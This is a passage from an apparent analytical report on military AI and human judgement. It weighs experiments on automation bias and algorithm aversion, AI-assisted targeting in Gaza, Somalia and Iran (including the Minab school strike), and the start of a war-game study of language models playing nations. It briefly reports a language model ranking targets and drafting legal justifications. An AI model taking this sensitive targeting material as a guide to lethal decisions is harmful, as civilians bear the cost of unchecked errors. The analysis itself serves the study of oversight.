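| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of trials with right advice, if half the advice was right | 90% | 89% |

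The estimates of 18.2% and 8.3% come from Kahn and colleagues' analysis of trials with wrong advice. The analysis adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The groups still differ after these adjustments, so the finding that cadets followed bad advice less often looks sound.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much less reliable. The rejection rate of nine in ten is hard to believe, and more likely results from how the researchers defined following advice. They counted advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer to match it. If a participant said "enemy" and the algorithm then agreed, there was nothing to change, and the trial apparently counted as a rejection. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant, but their totals are about twice as large as they would be if that were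 so.

As a rough estimate, if civilians' initial answers were right 70% of the time, correct advice would have differed from their answer in about 239 of 796 trials. The counts imply that they changed their answer in 78 of those, so they would have rejected the advice in about 67% of them. The real figure depends on how often the advice and the initial answer differed, which the published counts don't show.

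The similar rates also don't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the algorithm. During practice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If cadets stayed more accurate in the later rounds, correct advice matched their answers more often, and more of the responses counted as rejections were actually agreement. Because the counts mix agreement with rejection, they can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

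It is also hard to call a rejection an error in this test, because rejecting the advice was often sensible even though some of it was right. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the algorithm was about as accurate as a coin toss. A participant with any skill at the task would have done better on average by ignoring it, although participants couldn't know this.

### What protected the cadets

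Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have made the cadets more careful, but accept that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the idea that AI training mattered. Once they controlled for whether someone was a cadet, they detected no relationship between following wrong advice and a person's AI background, trust in AI or skill in the practice rounds.

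Cadets also differ from civilians in ways that the analysis may miss. The academy selects its students, and cadets who expect to command soldiers may take an aircraft recognition test more seriously than paid survey respondents do. About 55% of the invited cadets didn't complete the survey. The civilians took the test in 2022, before many people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The experiment is therefore evidence that the cadets behaved differently from the civilians, but weaker evidence that a particular course would make other officers behave as the cadets did.

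The results illustrate how groups with similar trust in AI can rely on it differently. Cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 and civilians' was 0.59, yet cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting, but also more likely to worry that it was dangerous and less likely to believe it was more accurate than people.

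Cadets responded similarly to human and artificial advisers, changing their answers in 6.5% of trials with an algorithm and 6.1% with an analyst. Reported testing made more difference. They changed 8.5% of answers when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had heard, but paying attention to claims about testing helps only if the claims are true, and in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

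### Fewer strikes approved when a machine is the source

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the planned comparison, in which participants would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts.

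Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

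The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the result strong evidence of algorithm aversion. That term implies a mistake, but approving fewer strikes is a mistake only if the rejected strikes should have gone ahead.

A careful officer could produce the same pattern by applying the threshold formula from the section on confidence scores. Suppose the officer believes human analysts identify targets correctly 95% of the time and the machine 85% of the time. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as missing a real target, the threshold for striking is 80%, and the officer approves targets from both sources. With more civilians nearby, a wrongful strike might be nine times as bad, which raises the threshold to 90%, and the officer approves only the analysts' targets. The officer applies the same rule to people and machines, but approves their targets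 at different rates when the possible harm is greatest.

Whether this officer is averse to algorithms depends on whether 85% is a fair estimate of the machine's accuracy. If tests in similar conditions show that the machine is right 95% of the time, the officer is rejecting good advice. If it is right only 70% of the time, the officer still trusts it too much. Comparing approval rates can't distinguish these cases, or show whether participants were too suspicious of the machine or too ready to believe human officers.

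A lower approval rate doesn't necessarily lead to fewer strikes. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that might find 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. An officer who approved 90% of the human-led process's targets would approve 90 in a year. If the same officer approved only 10% of the AI system's targets, they would approve 90 in 18 days.

### When an explanation helps

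The detail that closed the gap in *Black Box Warfare* is a form of explainable AI, a general name for features that show users what an output depends on. According to the abstract, these features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations. But an explanation can raise approvals without improving them. Suppose a system nominates 100 targets, of which 80 are right, and an officer reviews them with three different displays:

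| What the officer sees | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nomination alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Detail that sounds convincing | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Detail the officer can check | 72 | 6 | 78 |

Both kinds of detail raise approvals by about the same amount. With the convincing detail, 20% of approved strikes are still wrong, so people approve more wrong strikes than before. The checkable detail cuts that share to about 8%. The two displays would look almost equal in a study that measured only willingness to approve.

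A detail such as "Behaviour matches that of known fighters" can persuade an officer but gives them little to check. If the system instead reports that "This phone was at this address at 06:10 today", the officer can compare that with other reports and see whether the information is fresh. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that encourage people to verify outputs themselves. Explanations that are too simple or very hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

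### Labels that made no detectable difference

In 2024 Dobos and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to test machine advice on something participants could see for themselves. Each participant played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. The clips showed a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. Participants could shoot by clicking the mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

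Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision.

The trainees had plenty of room to improve. In the sharper version of one set of clips, the estimates imply about a 93% chance of a correct decision when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% when the stranger carried a camera. These figures assume a standard logistic model and average over clothing and labels. The trainees therefore seem to have shot at most of the people holding cameras, and correct labels should have been especially useful in those clips. However, the published model estimates one average effect of labels across rifles and cameras, so it could miss a benefit that appeared only with cameras.

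A finding of "no detectable difference" among 81 people also does not rule out a moderate effect. The uncertainty is wide enough that, for the same clips, correct labels could raise a 50% chance of a right decision to about 60% or lower it to 40%.

Dobos and colleagues offer two main explanations. They had told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People also tend to trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar device. Both explanations would apply less well to a system that searches phone records or thousands of old images, because an officer has no direct view of the evidence to rely on instead.

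### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. The officers read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war, and rated their trust in it from one to five. The descriptions varied randomly in nine features, such as the technology's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes the average rating.

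Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with moderate precision, the highest precision raised trust by 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original scale. International regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with some human control, although officers also gave lower ratings to fully manual systems. The highest number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points. Whether American adversaries or allies had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

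Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The effect of civilian deaths on officers' ratings suggests that his question measured something broader. An officer may expect a weapon to work reliably and still give it a low rating because they disapprove of the number of civilians killed. The ratings are useful evidence of what officers find acceptable, but they don't show how accurate officers expect the technology to be.

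The officers also never had to accept or reject advice. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but might still approve a machine's nomination during a busy night shift. Lushenko describes the study as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario concerned an Army technology in an existing war, which differs from a president's decision about whether to start one. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he notes that his sample doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

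### Why the results differ

The experiments put people in different positions and counted different things:

| Study | What participants could see | What the researchers measured | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | The aircraft, then the advice | Changes of answer | How often people follow wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence about a target, sometimes with more detail | Approval of strikes | Whether the source affects approval |
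| Dobos and colleagues | The person on video, sometimes with labels | Right decisions to shoot or hold fire | Whether labels improve or worsen decisions |
| Lushenko | A description of a technology and its effects | Ratings of trust | Which features officers find acceptable |

Some of the findings that seem to conflict measure different things. An officer could approve fewer strikes recommended by a machine than by an analyst, as in *Black Box Warfare*, and still approve too many that the machine was wrong to recommend. The cadets treated human and machine advisers almost alike, but they followed some wrong advice from the machine.

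It probably also matters whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view. In the aircraft test, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so following a wrong suggestion meant changing their answer. In target nomination, the machine's proposal comes first. An officer who has not yet formed a view has none to give up, and may notice fewer signs that the proposal is wrong. The aircraft test could therefore understate automation bias in targeting.

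Advice also has more influence when people can't easily check it. The Australian trainees watched the stranger for themselves and seem to have ignored the labels. The Israeli personnel depended on intelligence they hadn't produced themselves, and its source mattered until they received more detail.

High stakes don't reliably make people sceptical of AI advice. Lushenko cites experiments by Holbrook and colleagues (2024) in which people trusted AI too much when deciding whether to kill. An unreliable AI agent advised participants in a simulation of drone warfare, and the researchers reminded them that errors could kill children. The task was a simple model of deciding under uncertainty and didn't replicate military target identification, but it suggests that fear of a terrible mistake isn't enough to prevent over-reliance.

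None of the experiments reproduces months of use. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on their survey, too little time to grow complacent through hundreds of correct outputs. The aircraft test imposed tight time limits, but nobody was exhausted, had a commander waiting for an answer or faced a long queue of targets. Press reports from recent wars describe approvals made within seconds, under pressures that these studies didn't test.

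The aircraft test also couldn't measure one half of automation bias, the failure to act when a machine gives no warning, because its design let participants change an answer only after receiving advice.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

People in real accidents face pressure that experiments lack. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

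This counts as aversion only if the crew saw the correct information and disbelieved it. People under stress can also overlook a display, misread it or act on a colleague's mistaken report. The result would be the same, but a crew that distrusts an accurate system needs better evidence of its accuracy, while a crew that misreads it needs a clearer display.

Too much reliance on automation was involved in two separate accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn, who cite a 2004 British Ministry of Defence report among their sources, trace the accidents partly to failures in automatic tracking and in the system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a complicated series of human and machine failures, which an established practice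 of defaulting to the automated settings made easier.

That practice makes it less clear that the operators simply trusted the machine too much. An operator who leaves a system in automatic mode because the unit always does so is relying on it, whatever they privately believe. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that the organisation is at fault if commanders use standing procedures to tell staff to follow an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Teaching each operator about automation bias would do little good if the procedure stayed the same.

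People remember these cases because they ended in deaths, so they can't show how common either mistake is. They do show the danger of correcting for only one kind of error. Telling crews to be more suspicious of automation might have helped the airmen in 2003, but if Kahn and colleagues are right about the Vincennes, the same advice would have given that ship's crew another reason to ignore the correct identification.

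## Human review at wartime speed: Gaza, Somalia and Iran

In a hypothetical headquarters, 20 people each review proposed targets for ten hours a day, a total of 12,000 minutes. If software nominates 1,000 targets a day and one person reviews each, they have an average of 12 minutes per target. If it nominates 5,000, they have 2.4 minutes per target.

The number of wrong targets that get through is

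wrong approvals = nominations × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose also that 10% of nominations are wrong, and that reviewers miss a fifth of the errors when they have 12 minutes but half when they have 2.4:

| Nominations a day | Reviewers | Minutes each | Share wrong | Share of errors missed | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
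| 5,000 | 100 | 12 | 10% | 20% | 100 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 2.4 | 10% | 50% | 250 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 2.4 | 15% | 50% | 375 |

When the same 20 reviewers handle five times as many nominations, they wrongly approve 12.5 times as many, because they rush and miss more errors. Adding 80 reviewers would cut wrong approvals from 250 to 100, still five times the original 20. The last row shows what happens if the nominations also get worse, as they might if the software lists its strongest candidates first and staff work further down the list.

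Reviewers can give hard cases more time than easy ones. They could spend one minute on each of 4,000 easy cases and still have eight minutes for each of the 1,000 hard ones. But they would need to know which cases are easy, and a building that a database has listed as military for years can look like an easy case.

Nobody has published all these numbers for a real war. For Gaza, anonymous officers have described an error rate and a review time, but Israel disputes their account. For Somalia, there are counts of civilian deaths, but no evidence of which strikes involved AI. For Iran, there are target volumes and a fairly detailed account of one disastrous mistake.

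### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Israel acknowledges using the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 the military said on its website that the system helped it produce targets at a fast pace. Aviv Kochavi, who had commanded the Israeli armed forces until that January, told the news site Ynet that the software had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and that the military attacked half of them. Intelligence staff had previously found about 50 a year.

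Lavender reportedly marked people instead of buildings, and most of the public evidence about it comes from anonymous officers. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to these officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely their data resembled that of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. Signs that raised a score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

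The officers said that intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. Commanders then allowed wide use of the list, about two weeks into the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, the 20 reviewers in the invented headquarters could get through 36,000 names in a day.

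If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been listed wrongly. That isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. The check also compared Lavender's results with other intelligence, which could itself be wrong. The officers said commanders sometimes lowered the score at which a person counted as a militant. The names added this way would probably have been less reliable than those in the sample, so the 90% figure wouldn't apply to them.

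A 20-second check of this kind could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had inherited a militant's old phone. It would miss close to 100% of the errors involving men.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to, because an army can require an independent check while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The public has only the recollections of six people and a denial from the military they criticised. Records of how long each approval took and what the reviewer opened could show what happened in practice.

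Later reporting focused more on how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a New York Times investigation of December 2024, describes an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. In earlier fighting, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and limits of ten or more civilians were rare. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces followed the law.

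Limits like this can save more civilians than catching identification errors. In a hypothetical example, 100 strikes each kill the person they were aimed at and an average of three bystanders, and ten of the strikes are aimed at the wrong person. The strikes kill 310 civilians. A perfect review that stopped the ten wrong strikes would save 40. A stricter limit that halved the number of bystanders killed would save 150, even if reviewers caught none of the errors.

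### Somalia: deaths before and after Maven

Gaza has no clear period without AI for comparison. The US campaign in Somalia does, because the journalist Katrina Manson dates Project Maven's arrival there to December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The US news site The Intercept published the analysis in November 2026 with Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm.

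According to the Airwars version of Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), US special forces received Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The first three rows of this table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, and the fourth is derived from them.

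| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. One or two very deadly strikes could explain those 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one, so chance alone could easily produce the rise.

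The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the technology. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began using private contractors more widely. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one.

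The pace of strikes already depended on policy. Common Dreams quotes a count by the writer Dave DeCamp of 48 US airstrikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years in office, compared with 63 in 2019 alone. This doesn't rule out a role for Maven, which was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. Looser rules may have allowed more strikes while Maven supplied the targets, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects.

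The death count is uncertain too. Common Dreams also quotes an Airwars estimate that US forces had killed at least 92 civilians, apparently over the whole Somali campaign. The two periods in the new comparison already add up to 104, so Airwars has probably revised its records or used different criteria. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, acknowledges only six deaths, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*, an Arabic article that relays Guardian reporting. The same article puts Airwars' upper estimate at 170.

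Some of that gap may depend on who counts as a civilian. A document that The Intercept (2019) obtained shows that AFRICOM tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The document and a former special operations commander's remarks suggested that AFRICOM might count all men of military age killed in its strikes as combatants. Looser targeting standards can also lead officials to classify more of the dead as combatants (The Intercept, 2020). Official figures could therefore stay low while civilian deaths rose. AFRICOM did reopen several cases in response to Airwars' evidence.

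The Intercept's analysis includes no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's developer, said its technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. Neither Palantir nor Shabibi can cite a comparison of strikes with and without AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. According to Airwars, the US first publicly linked AI to particular strikes in February 2024, when Central Command's technology chief said Maven had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria.

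A useful comparison would match strikes made with Maven against strikes made without it in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon has the records for this. Until somebody makes that comparison, the Somalia figures are good evidence that civilian deaths rose after Maven came into use, but weak evidence that Maven caused the rise. They also don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer.

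A detector can contribute to deaths without mislabelling anything. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger, Barakat, later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but a person still had to decide whether it was a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

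### Target volumes in the Iran war

The daily target volumes in the invented headquarters come from Manson's account of Maven in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She said the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are for capacity, not the number of targets the US attacked.

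US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day, or 7% of Manson's higher figure for what Maven could process. The White House said all the targets were legitimate military targets.

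These numbers don't measure how long anyone spent on a target. Planners chose many of the first day's targets before the war began, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 would be misleading. The Pentagon also hasn't said how many people reviewed them. There is better evidence that preparation got faster. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven, according to officials interviewed for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times.

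Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could see little about why the system had flagged them. This looks like the automation bias that some of the experiments found and others did not. However, it is one soldier's behaviour, and accepting a potential target comes before approving a strike. Officers at the later steps may have caught his mistakes, or they may have assumed that he had already checked.

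### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities have given totals of 168 and at least 175, the latter quoted by Human Rights Watch (2026).

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The US target database still listed it as military, although an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019 (see the section on confidence scores). The school had a website, and the changes were visible in recent commercial satellite images. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch.

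Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg how the old entry got through. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, which left staff less time to finalise targets. Somebody entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

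Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. CNN's sources said officials ignored the platform's alerts, in which case the remedy is to make staff act on warnings. According to Bloomberg's sources, however, staff trusted a check that the software didn't perform. Both accounts could be true of different people in the same headquarters.

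Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. These specialists map where civilians live and work, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Their review was not compulsory, but it had become routine. The officials aren't sure that a review would have caught the mistake.

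The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that none of this shows an AI system chose the school by itself. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied the old data. That explains where the error began, but not why it got through so many checks. Maven helped staff quickly turn a bad record into a recommended target, and some of them apparently thought it had also checked the record. It isn't publicly known whether Maven's ranking moved the school up the list.

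Better image recognition would probably not have helped. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but nobody has suggested that it misidentified the school in an image. The missiles hit the intended building, but the information about what the building was used for was false.

More time might not have helped either, unless reviewers used it to check another source. An officer who spent 12 minutes rereading the same database entry would probably still have approved the target, but might have seen the football pitch after two minutes with a recent image. Military Times reports that Maven used the language model Claude to help rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. If a model drafts a justification from an outdated record, a lawyer who reads only the draft will not learn about the school.

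In September the United Nations' independent fact-finding mission on Iran went beyond a finding of negligence, concluding that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, had not adequately verified it, and had knowingly taken a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. This differs from the account of an old entry carried forward by mistake, though an unverified report about a commander could have made the old entry more persuasive.

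Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility and noted that the US had left the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission.

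The Pentagon's report could settle some of these points, but officials have been slow to release it. People involved told Bloomberg that it had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites accounts that Hegseth's advisers wanted to wait until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said officially that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in the House and Senate would require the report to be released to Congress.

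More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether a person verified the target. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, held a hearing on AI targeting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, and that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The Minab strike supports their point about approval, since people could approve it at several stages without establishing what the building was. It is weaker evidence that speed was the main cause, because the database had been wrong for years before there was any pressure to act quickly.

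This case isn't enough to estimate the campaign's error rate. One known mistake among the first 1,000 targets would be a rate of 0.1%, but mistakes that kill fewer people or happen far from journalists are less likely to become known. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, there would be 130 mistakes. Investigators would need to check a random sample of the targets to estimate the actual rate.

### What happens to the time saved

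Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, defended the use of AI in Iran in a video message in March. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes him as saying the tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He has also said that people keep final authority over what to attack and when.

Staff who no longer have to collect records from a dozen systems can spend more time working out what the records mean. They might notice that a family has moved in next door to a target, or find a time of day when a building is empty. Software can also recheck every target on a list whenever new information arrives, which no human staff could do. Palantir added a feature of this kind after Minab. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it checks for reasons to disqualify a target and has already found some anomalies.

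Whether speed gives people more time for judgement depends on how many targets they then have to review. Suppose that each 12-minute review in the invented headquarters used to consist of eight minutes of gathering records and four minutes of judgement, and that software cuts the gathering to one minute:

| Nominations a day | Minutes per target | Minutes left for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, without the software | 12 | 4 |
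| 1,000, with the software | 12 | 11 |
| 2,400, with the software | 5 | 4 |
| 5,000, with the software | 2.4 | 1.4 |

At the old volume, the software almost triples the time available to judge each target. At 2,400 nominations that gain disappears, and at 5,000 each target gets about a third of the time it had before. A commander who wants the benefit Cooper describes therefore has to limit the number of nominations or add reviewers.

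The available evidence on Iran suggests that commanders used much of the saved time to attack more targets sooner. Preparation shrank from hours to minutes, the first day's target list was very long, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who specialised in protecting civilians. Planners wanted to strike quickly to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. A quick success could also save lives on both sides, although no published analysis shows that it did here.

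### When every target is lawful

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that software could greatly increase destruction even if every target were lawful and correctly identified.

The laws of war forbid some attacks, but they don't require a force to carry out the others. Shereshevsky writes that armies often leave lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and strike them all. That last limit has protected many people, though no one intended it to. A system that finds far more targets removes part of this limit and brings armies closer to doing the most the law allows. Shereshevsky and Shany call this an erosion of restraint, and think the danger is greatest where hatred between the sides has already weakened the other reasons to hold back.

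The law limits total civilian harm less than one might expect because commanders weigh that harm strike by strike. Suppose a lawful strike kills two bystanders on average, and the military advantage justifies those deaths each time. A force that finds and attacks 100 such targets will kill about 200 bystanders, and one that finds and attacks 1,000 will kill about 2,000, but the formula for wrong approvals gives zero for both.

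Shereshevsky calls the argument theoretical, and there are reasons to doubt that more targets must mean more deaths. A commander who needs to destroy only 100 targets could use a list of 1,000 to choose those with the fewest civilians nearby. An army without such software might bomb just as widely with worse information. Shereshevsky leaves open whether destruction in a bitter urban war would be much lower without it. Kochavi's figures from 2021 fit the argument reasonably well, since Israel attacked 50 of the 100 new targets it produced each day, while its intelligence staff had once found 50 in a year. But the figures don't show how many buildings Israel would have attacked without the Gospel.

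Shany and Shereshevsky discuss one remedy, a stricter limit on civilian harm when software has helped to find the target. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow harm to civilians only when the target was especially valuable. States would have to agree on which targets qualify, and an army at war has an incentive to call most targets valuable. A fixed limit could also encourage the defending side to move fighters and equipment in among civilians, where more strikes would be off limits.

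## Language models, crisis decisions and nuclear command

Commanders in the Iran war chose thousands of targets. Governments decide whether to start a war far less often, and AI has much less data to draw on for those decisions.

The small number of past crises makes a model's forecasts hard to test. Suppose a model gave an 80% forecast in each of 20 crises and was right in 16 of them. Its calibration would look perfect, but with so few cases its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The model's training data probably also included the outcomes of those crises, so its record may reflect recall more than forecasting ability.

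Adversaries also adapt. In the rail yard example, analysts put the chance of an attack at 30% if bridging equipment had arrived. They based that figure on years when the neighbour had no reason to stage a delivery. If the neighbour learns that bridging equipment alarms the minister, it can send some as a bluff or hide it before a real attack.

Even with better forecasts, a government would still have to decide which goals to pursue, just as a commander with a confidence score still has to decide whether to strike. One minister may care most about holding an alliance together and another about avoiding war.

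Officials also learn little from outcomes. If a minister reinforces the border after a warning of attack and no attack follows, either the warning was wrong or the reinforcement deterred the attack. Officials may not find out which until the neighbouring country opens its archives.

### What governments use and what is still a proposal

The best-documented uses at this level are reading and drafting, such as the CIA's machine-written report and Maven's document tools. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a State Department hub that encourages diplomats to experiment with AI, and an Air Force platform on which service members can try language models. Neither the hub nor the platform is evidence that anyone has used a model's answers in a crisis.

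Armed forces have tested models on planning too. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was trying out five language models in a simulated conflict. A colonel on the Pentagon team said the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term".

Other uses remain proposals or predictions. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to play a growing part in judging how far a crisis might escalate and in communicating with the other side. No head of government is publicly known to have relied on a model's recommendation about whether to go to war, so most of the evidence on what models would recommend comes from games and questionnaires.

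### Eight simulated nations

Rivera and colleagues built a world of eight invented nations and had the same language model play all of them. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn a nation could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models from 2023 ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 simulations.

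They sorted actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4. A step towards peace scored −2, a neutral action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A nation's escalation score for a turn was the sum of its actions' scores.

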